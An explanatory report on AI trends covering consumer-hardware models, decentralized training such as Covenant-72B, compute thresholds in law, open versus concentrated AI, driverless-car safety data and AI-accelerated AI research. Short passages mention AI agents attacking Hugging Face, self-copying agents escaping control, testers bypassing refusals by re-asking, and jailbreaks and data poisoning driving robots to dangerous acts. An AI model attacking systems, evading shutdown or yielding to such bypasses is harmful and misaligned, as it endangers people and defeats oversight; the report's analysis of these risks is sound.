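In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from no more than a year earlier. A card with 24 GB of memory can hold Google's Gemma 4 31B, for example, because the model's roughly 31 billion weights take up about 15.5 GB when stored at 4 bits each. The hybrid designs that need less memory for long texts would let the remaining memory hold longer ones.

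The shop owner could run such a model on her own computer. Her accounts would never leave the building and no company could change or withdraw the model, but a thief could use one just as privately.

Personal devices are limited in how much inference they can run. A home computer that writes 50 tokens a second takes more than two days to write 10 million. Twenty rented servers could divide the work and finish in a few hours. Personal devices will therefore probably handle private and routine work, while the longest jobs stay in data centres.

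### Training across distant sites

Training usually requires chips to share their results after every batch of examples, so developers put the chips close together and connect them with very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in the ordinary way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years.

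DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, gets around this by having the sites communicate far less often.

1. Every site starts with the same weights, *θ*.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for many steps, called inner steps, without contacting the others. Site *r* ends with weights *θ*ᵣ.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved, Δᵣ = *θ* − *θ*ᵣ, and sends this to the others.
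4. In an outer step, all the sites update the shared weights using the average of these changes. In simplified form, *θ*′ = *θ* − α × average(Δᵣ), where α sets the size of the step.
5. The next round starts from *θ*′.

The inventors used up to 500 inner steps, which cuts communication by a factor of 500, with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of sites, because copies that train separately drift in different directions. According to Epoch, moving from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held up to 10,000 sites, training would need about six times as much computation as it would at one site.

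#### Covenant-72B

The largest well-documented run of this kind produced a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Anyone with suitable hardware could join. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

Each participant trained for 30 inner steps, which took about 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging the resulting changes to the model. The software split the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Sending all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each would have required about 146 times as much data and taken far longer. Each participant saved what it hadn't sent and added it to later rounds.

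Because strangers could join, a validator program tested whether each participant's update reduced the model's errors, and whether it helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. The second check made it harder to copy someone else's work. On average, about 24 participants submitted updates in each round, and the system used updates from about 17 of them.

The resulting model performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It scored higher on the MMLU exam (67.1 per cent against 65.6) but lower on a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). *ImportAI 449* (2026) notes that LLaMA 2 dates from 2023. The training run used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations (6 × 72 billion parameters × 1.1 trillion tokens). Epoch roughly estimates that Grok 4, from July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶, about 1,000 times as many.

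Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* has since announced distributed training of a model with 100 billion weights, which would be larger than Covenant-72B. The claim comes from the developer, and the number of weights alone doesn't show how much computation the training used.

#### Could such runs catch up?

The computation used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. Epoch estimated in December 2025 that internet runs would catch up with frontier runs in five and a half years if both rates held, but it doesn't expect this to happen by 2030. The difficulty is finding enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have carried out about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak power. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's could reach 3 × 10²⁷,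 but it would need about $30 billion of equipment.

Training over the internet could matter for regulation much sooner. Covenant-72B would have needed 21 times as much computation to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level at which stricter EU rules apply. If the computation used in such runs grows 20-fold a year, one could reach that level in the spring of 2027.

A government could still intervene in such a run. Every participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are built for data centres, and exchanged updates through storage run by the company Cloudflare. A later project could switch to another storage company, but it would still need chips that only a few manufacturers can make.

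Large companies can use similar methods to train one model across several of their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that several frontier models have already been trained at more than one site. Splitting a run makes it easier to find enough electricity, but it changes little for regulators, because one company still owns the sites and controls the weights.

### Rules based on training compute

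Legislators have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny because developers can estimate it before training begins and because it used to track capability fairly well. The main laws set different compute thresholds.

| Law | Threshold | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities |
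| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | A similar revenue test |

Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training takes:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

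This is just below the EU threshold. Running the model takes about two operations per weight per token, so once it has processed 45 trillion tokens for customers, use will have taken as much computation as training. None of that use counts towards the threshold, even if customers have the model reason 1,000 times longer than its developer ever did. Further training does count, as does computation the developer uses to generate training data. A large round of reinforcement learning could easily add the 10²⁴ operations needed to reach the threshold.

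Epoch's estimates suggest that real models already fit the thresholds badly.

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4 but falls below the EU's computation threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. Kimi K2.5 also scored about the same as Grok 4 with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation. GPT-5 would be above the EU threshold but below California's. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but an error by a factor of two or three wouldn't change the comparison with Kimi K2.5.

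A fixed threshold therefore becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. It may still work as a first filter, because the most capable models will probably still use a lot of training compute. Ord suggests that a law could keep the 10²⁶ threshold for most models and add a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to reason at length. This would catch more of the dangerous models but make the law more complicated.

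#### Regulating by capability

A regulator could instead test what a model can do. Ord says the tests should allow a lot of inference compute, since a model that fails with 10,000 tokens may succeed with 10 million. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. EU law would allow a threshold based on capability, but California would have to amend its law to use one.

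A capability test measures danger much more directly than training compute does, but it costs more and can be run only once the model exists. The result also depends on the tester's skill, because better prompts or tools might reveal an ability that the first test missed. Post-training can change the result too, so a regulator would have to test GLM-5.3 even if it had already tested GLM-5.2, which has the same base model.

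#### Regulating by developer

Another proposal, by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, is to regulate the companies at the frontier instead of individual models. For example, a company that spent more than a certain amount on AI research might have to report on all its work. California and New York partly take this approach by using revenue tests.

Ord thinks this approach could help with models that companies improve in private, because the duties would apply even before a release. It would also cover a company whose risk comes from many models working together. But it would miss a small firm that retrains someone else's open-weight model, and it would be hard to apply to a training run like Covenant-72B if 70 participants each contributed a little. Using company rules for the frontier and capability tests for widely available models would cover more cases than using either alone.

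### Concentrated or widespread AI

If a few companies run all the powerful AI systems, they can monitor use, fix a faulty safeguard for everyone at once and cut off an attacker. But this control also gives a lot of power to those companies and to any government that can give them orders. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, considers this trade-off in a personal essay, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He worries that a government could use AI against its opponents, since AI systems won't resign or leak as human officials might. He wants the press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee government to have strong models of their own.

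Widely available models make customers less dependent on one supplier, which matters when access can end suddenly, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model's internals. During the July attack by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

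Nobody can recall an open-weight model after someone misuses it. Users can also remove its safeguards, which may be weak to begin with. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks, and that they block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it tested against. Loss of control would also become harder to reverse, since an agent that copied itself could run on far more machines.

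The two outcomes can occur together. The Government Office for Science expects the frontier to remain highly concentrated up to 2030 while capabilities behind it become widely available. In that case, the safeguards on a closed model mainly give defenders time to prepare before an open model can do the same things. How much that time helps depends on what defenders need to do. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because agents can find flaws and install fixes for organisations that can't afford security staff. A few months could be enough for that if the organisations act quickly, although the Firefox attacks show how little time they may have once a fix is public. Defences against biological attack, such as early detection of viruses and faster vaccine production, could take years to build, so a lag of four to eight months would give much less protection.

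## What changes when AI controls machines and infrastructure?

AI systems already drive paying passengers in more than ten American cities, and they have been in far fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human drivers there. Robots that can do varied work on request are much less advanced. An AI system that controls a machine can hurt someone before anyone corrects its mistake, and thousands of machines can fail at once if they share software or a network. Speed limits, force limits and emergency stops reduce the danger because they don't depend on the AI making a good decision.

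### From an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction, and produces movements. Designs differ, but a typical one controls a robot arm like this:

1. An encoder cuts each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The software adds the instruction, as tokens, and often the positions of the robot's joints.
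2. A transformer processes all of this together. Attention links the words "red cup" to the patches that show a red cup.
3. The model produces the next movement. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, writes movements as tokens. Its developers divided the range of each number, such as how far the hand moves sideways, into 256 steps. If the hand can move 5 centimetres either way, each step is about 0.4 millimetres. Some newer models produce a short stretch of smooth movement all at once.
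4. An ordinary control program turns the movement into currents for the motors. The cameras take new images and the loop repeats, usually several times a second.

A basic VLA goes straight from images to movement, whereas a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC first predicts the results of many possible actions.

Developers usually start with a model trained on text and pictures from the internet. Such a model already connects the word "cup" with images of cups. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Each recording pairs camera images with the operator's movements, and the model learns to predict the movements from the images.

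Text can't replace the recordings because it rarely contains the numbers a robot needs. Martin Hebert, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP that a person with a sore knee walks a little differently without thinking about it. People hardly ever write such adjustments down. But recordings are slow to make. A million 30-second recordings would take more than 8,000 hours of an operator's time.

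### Machines in paid use

Driverless taxis are the furthest along in deployment. In July 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, served anyone with its app in more than ten cities and was preparing driverless trips for employees in four more. Its cars cover over 4 million miles a week. China's largest provider is Baidu, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

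Factory robots are far more common, but most repeat movements that an engineer programmed. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024.

Humanoid robots have done little paid work by comparison. Agility Robotics reported in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia, where the logistics company GXO pays to use them. Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during a pilot at a BMW factory. Both jobs consist of a few movements repeated many times. Videos of humanoids cooking or folding clothes are demonstrations, and a company can film many attempts and publish only the best one.

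### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

The best peer-reviewed evidence comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Compared with people driving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, and none of 11 types of crash was significantly more common.

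Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table gives the number of vehicles in crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The human injury rate includes a correction for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without it, the rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink to about 74 per cent.

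The figure for serious injuries is less certain. It is based on about three crashes, when human drivers would have had about 58. With so few, the true reduction could plausibly be between 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't driven enough miles. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet that was no safer would have about a 7 per cent chance of driving 271 million miles without one.

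Newer cars are safer than old ones whoever drives them, which might explain some of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study that tested this over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars in general, so the age of the cars explains very little.

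The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Waymo did the updated analysis itself, although other researchers can check it against public crash reports. The results cover city streets with little snow and exclude freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has mapped in advance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) looked at every driverless operator that reports crashes to the US government and found a mix of crash types that fits Waymo's results, but it didn't measure crash rates. Neither study shows that another company's cars, or a humanoid robot in a kitchen, would be as safe.

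### What people gain

Waymo estimates that, at its present scale, it prevents one serious-injury crash about every eight days. Driverless cars also let people who can't drive, including blind people, travel alone. Robots could take over work in mines, chemical plants and burning buildings, where people now risk their lives. They would protect people only if they finished the job, since anyone who has to go in to free a stuck robot faces the same danger as before.

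### Mistakes and attacks that reach the physical world

If a shop's AI agent deletes a year of sales records, the owner can restore them from a backup, but she can't undo the injury if a robot in her stockroom crushes someone's hand. People also have less time to step in when AI controls a machine. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres in one second.

Safeguards built for chatbots cover little of the risk from AI that controls machines and infrastructure. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter that checks text doesn't check whether a movement is safe, so an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous action. For example, a robot told to "heat the tin of soup" could cause an explosion by putting a sealed tin on the stove.

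An attacker can exploit the same gap by sending false signals to a car's sensors, making it brake for an obstacle that isn't there, or by corrupting training data so that a robot behaves dangerously only in certain scenes. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers on such risks, warns that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, could make a robot carry out prohibited actions. Researchers ran many of the attacks on stored images or in simulators, so the results show what is possible but give little idea of how often it would happen on a street.

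### When human help comes too slowly

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. According to Waymo (2025), requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each request takes two minutes. Ten helpers can answer 300 requests an hour, which covers the usual 200. If a blackout makes every car ask three times an hour, 3,000 requests arrive in the first hour and 2,700 are still waiting at the end of it. A new request would then wait nine hours.

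Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. More staff might not have been enough, because a power cut can also disable the mobile network that carries the requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes a worse scenario, in which hundreds of stopped cars block the roads after an earthquake.

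### Fleets that fail together

Suppose a company runs 100,000 machines, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any day. On average, ten fail each day, but the number that fail on the worst day depends on whether the machines fail for separate reasons or for the same one.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Most days | between 4 and 17 | none |
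| Worst day in ten years | about 23 | a 31% chance of a day when all 100,000 fail |

A repair team can deal with 23 stranded machines, but no company could quickly clear 100,000, and ambulances might not get past them. Testing one machine can't show whether machines would fail separately or through a shared fault, because its chance of failure is the same in both cases. Crash rates per mile don't show the difference either, until the shared fault happens.

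Baidu had a smaller failure of this kind in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. More than 100 of its robotaxis stopped at about the same time, some in the middle lanes of ring roads (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police blamed a suspected system failure and reported no injuries (Caixin Global, 2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic (GDN Online), and people were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). China then suspended new licences for cars at this level of automation, which also affected Baidu's competitors.

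Companies can limit how many machines fail at once by updating a fleet in stages. If only a tenth of a fleet of 100,000 machines gets new software at first, a fault in it stops 10,000 machines instead of all 100,000. Staged updates don't help with a fault in something every machine uses, such as a map service or the mobile network. To handle that kind of fault, each machine needs a way to reach a safe place without outside help.

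### Which older safety methods still work

Engineers made industrial machines safe long before those machines used neural networks. Feng and colleagues describe three stages of safety standards. The first, for industrial robots, dealt with broken parts and faulty programs. The second, for robots that work beside people, added limits on force and pressure based on what a human body can withstand. The newest deals with bad decisions by machines that aren't malfunctioning. Each stage adds to the earlier ones, so a learning robot still needs the older protections.

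| Older method | Does it work with a learned controller? |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and plans for it | Partly, because nobody can list every situation in a street or a home |
| Failure rates calculated from the parts | Yes for brakes and motors, no for the network's decisions |
| Limits on speed and force | Yes, if a separate simple system enforces them |
| Certified emergency stops | Yes where stopping is safe, but a stopped car can block a road and a humanoid without power falls over |

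The failure-rate problem is the hardest to overcome. One widely used safety level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate a relay's failure rate from records of how relays wear out, but a neural network's mistakes come from unfamiliar situations. To support a claim of meeting this level by testing alone, a company would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots running day and night would take four months to log those hours, and the company might have to start again after each update. If the robots kept learning after release, the test results would always describe an earlier version of the system.

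A separate limit, like the cap on each of V-JEPA 2-AC's moves, avoids the problem. For a robot on wheels, a simple monitor can allow a speed *v* only if

*vr* + *v*²/(2*a*) < *d*

where *r* is the reaction time, *a* is how hard the brakes slow the robot and *d* is the distance to the nearest person. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking of 2 metres per second squared and a person one metre away, the top speed is about 1.6 metres a second. The monitor still has to measure *d* correctly, so an attacker who fooled the distance sensor could defeat it, and it does nothing about a robot that hands someone the wrong medicine.

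Developers make decisions of that kind using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo prepares one before it releases its software. A safety case can combine simulations, road tests and hard limits, but it can be wrong if its writers missed a danger.

### Power grids and weapons

Grid operators mostly use AI to forecast demand and advise staff. The danger of giving it direct control is again that many devices might act together. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. Protective equipment at about 60 data centres switched them to backup power, and 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared almost at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability. Operators had to cut generation to keep the grid stable. The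 equipment followed fixed rules and didn't use AI. If copies of one AI system managed 100,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each, and all the batteries started charging at once, they would add 500 megawatts of demand.

Today's AI systems depend on people to run power stations and repair data centres. If robots did that work instead, people would lose one of their surest ways of shutting down a system that had escaped their control.

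Militaries have a reason to want autonomous drones, because an enemy can jam the radio link that a human pilot needs. But a drone operating without a radio link also can't receive an order to stop. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against retreating fighters in 2020. The panel described weapons programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, but it didn't establish that a drone had chosen its own target in any particular attack.

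## Could AI research done by AI bring these changes sooner?

AI systems now do part of the research that produces their successors. If every developer doubled its pace of progress, as METR estimates Anthropic has done, and kept that pace, the ten years to 2036 would bring as much progress as twenty years at the old pace. Design changes that seem unlikely by 2036, such as a complete switch to latent reasoning, would in effect have twice as long to happen. If the pace kept rising, several of these changes could arrive within a year or two of each other.

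People call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) of METR note that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which is already happening. Others reserve it for AI that improves itself without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses this stricter meaning, and says that we have not reached that stage and that it is not inevitable.

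### How research could speed itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that economists use for innovation in general. It tracks software efficiency, *A*, which doubles when developers need only half as much computation to train a model of a given ability. The training time needed to match GPT-2's skill at predicting text fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure efficiency doubled roughly every nine months. In the model,

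growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

where *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 52 per cent, while each doubling of *A* lowers it by about 29 per cent. Human researchers would have to increase their effort by about 78 per cent with every doubling of *A* just to keep the pace steady.

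If AI does the research and the effort it supplies grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β), or *A*^0.1 with these values. Each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before (2^−0.1). Progress speeds up whenever λ is larger than β. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ | Each doubling compared with the last | Doubling time after ten doublings | Time for the first ten |
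|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 107% | 24 months | 13.9 years |
| 0.5 | 100% | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 93% | 6 months | 7.5 years |
| 0.7 | 87% | 3 months | 5.8 years |

The acceleration is mild at first, but with λ at 0.6, all the later doubling times add up to about 15 years, at which point *A* would be infinite. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Real capabilities can't become infinite, so some limit missing from the model would have to slow the growth before then.

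A sudden jump in research effort could matter more than the exponents. If a company went from 1,000 researchers to the equivalent of 100,000 by running AI, the model implies that research would move about 16 times as fast (100^0.6). A doubling that used to take 12 months would take a little over three weeks.

### When chips for experiments run short

That calculation covers only the thinking involved in research, but researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

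Suppose research effort depends on both labour and computing: *R* = labour^(1/3) × computing^(2/3). The one-third exponent roughly matches an estimate of the share of a model's development cost that goes to researchers' salaries. If AI multiplies the labour while the chips stay the same, the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(0.2 − 0.5), or *A*^(−0.3). Each doubling then takes 23 per cent longer than the last, so after ten doublings the doubling time has risen from 12 months to eight years. The hundredfold jump in labour would speed up research by a factor of only 2.5.

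Even this version assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for missing experiments. If extra thinking can't, more AI researchers add nothing once all the chips are busy. One attempt to measure how far developers can substitute labour for computing was inconclusive. But the supply of chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. More efficient software also lets developers run more experiments on each chip, although they may still have to test a design at full size to find out whether it works.

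Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close AI progress is to accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. For that to happen, they calculate, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4. Another gain of that size would make research about 8 times as productive at the estimated rate, but acceleration would require about 29 times. They judge that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research has so far been too weak to cause acceleration, but is strengthening. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's co-authors, call these numbers very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

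### What companies and outsiders have measured

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. A personal blog post, *2027* by therandomarchivist, collects several of their figures. Two outside groups have also investigated. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026).

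| What was measured | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research tasks that Claude leads | Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | METR, from Anthropic's data | 1.9 times the pace before October 2025 |
| Agents' working time at OpenAI | OpenAI | 3.1 days for each human working day by August |
| Time to train a small model after GPT-6.2 Astra rewrote the process | OpenAI | 43% less |
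| Agents' answers to two open research questions | The researchers who had worked on the same questions | Rejected both |

The 26 per cent doesn't measure how much faster research is going, because the tasks Claude leads might be easy or unimportant. In September, OpenAI claimed to have built an automated research intern, but by this it means a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. METR's estimate of pace is more useful. It uses scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, including those of unreleased models, and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Zvi notes that Anthropic had already put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which doesn't confirm a doubling.

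METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. That figure may be the better guide to when new designs will arrive, because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

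Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model report that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This could be compatible with progress becoming only twice as fast. In the model with scarce chips, 12 times the labour multiplies research effort by 2.3 and the pace of progress by only 1.6.

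Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Estimates based on the amount of code are also uncertain. Anthropic reports that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) infers from this that each researcher's output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree, and the inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

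Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the company's redactions make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. But he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

### Which designs AI can improve

AI has had its clearest successes in work that a program can check quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra rewrote a training process to run about 1.75 times as fast, but only for a small model in short experiments. In a test called RSI Arena, ten agents each received a base model and a budget for experiments, and all ten turned their model into a working assistant. GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76 per cent of the gap to a reference model.

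For the loop to sustain itself, the improved system must also be better at making the next improvement. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) describes AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions of itself. The later versions also did better on unfamiliar tasks, but nobody has shown that they were better at improving another version. Wen (2026) surveys the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and finds some progress of this kind in limited settings, but no reliable acceleration.

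Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with new architectures than with running models efficiently, because testing a new architecture costs much more. An architecture that does well in small models can also lose its advantage in large ones, as the hybrids in Merrill and colleagues' experiments partly did. None of the results above is a new architecture that kept its advantage at frontier scale, and Huxiu reports that most agents in one benchmark didn't alter the core learning algorithm. Research done by AI will therefore probably bring cheaper inference and better training recipes sooner than a replacement for the transformer.

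Some of the easy gains will also run out. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and progress then slows until the rest improves.

To find new designs, AI would also need judgement about which experiments are worth running. Estimates of progress on TasteVal, a benchmark of this skill, differ widely depending on the measure. On a measure based on the computation used for experiments, performance recently doubled about every three months (16-fold a year). On a stricter measure, the quality achieved with a fixed budget, it doubled every 14.6 months (about 1.8-fold a year). After new results on creativity and research judgement, Jack Clark of Anthropic moved his forecast for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027.

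### The dispute over an intelligence explosion

METR's report brought some forecasts forward by more than a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI researchers so capable that a company would rather rely on them alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

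The forecast starts from the share of the speed-up that AI caused. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 in METR's estimate, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Simple extrapolations from recent trends give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulations that match the 1.7 figure.

I trust that last date least. Even on its most aggressive settings, the same model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model has a serious error, which restricting the simulations wouldn't fix. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

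Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article describes his forecast as an outlier even among people who fear extreme risks from AI.

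Naam doubts that benchmarks reflect real research. He finds in companies' own records that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out training computation as the cause, but spending on staff, data and experiments could still have contributed.

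Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI to become central to AI research without making progress explosive. He thinks adding agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. In the growth model, this would mean a low λ. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, but it had too little data to rule acceleration out.

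Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, rejects the idea of self-improving AI. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he argues that AI would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a good objection to AI improving itself without human help, but AI can still speed up research while people supply the chips and run the tests.

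There is fairly good evidence that AI has sped up research at one leading company, but weak evidence on whether this speed-up will lead to further ones. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a middle case, in which AI improves rapidly at optimising AI software but much more slowly at other work, where it lacks data. The design of language models could then change several times before household robots improved much.

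### Faster safety research, less time to test

Faster research would bring the benefits of better AI sooner, and some of it could make AI safer. Agents could run thousands of experiments on probes, or measure how each change in architecture affects monitorability. But safety work may speed up less than other research because much of it is hard to check, and AI did badly at hard-to-check work in METR's November tests. If AI made work on new designs twice as fast and safety work 1.3 times as fast, then after three years developers would have done six years' worth of design work and 3.9 years' worth of safety work.

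Some tests also take a fixed amount of time. If a developer adopts a new design every 12 months and expert testing takes three months, it has nine months to act on the results. If it adopts a new design every four months, it has one month. At one every two months, the next design arrives before the tests are finished. Drift in a system that keeps learning might not appear within three months.

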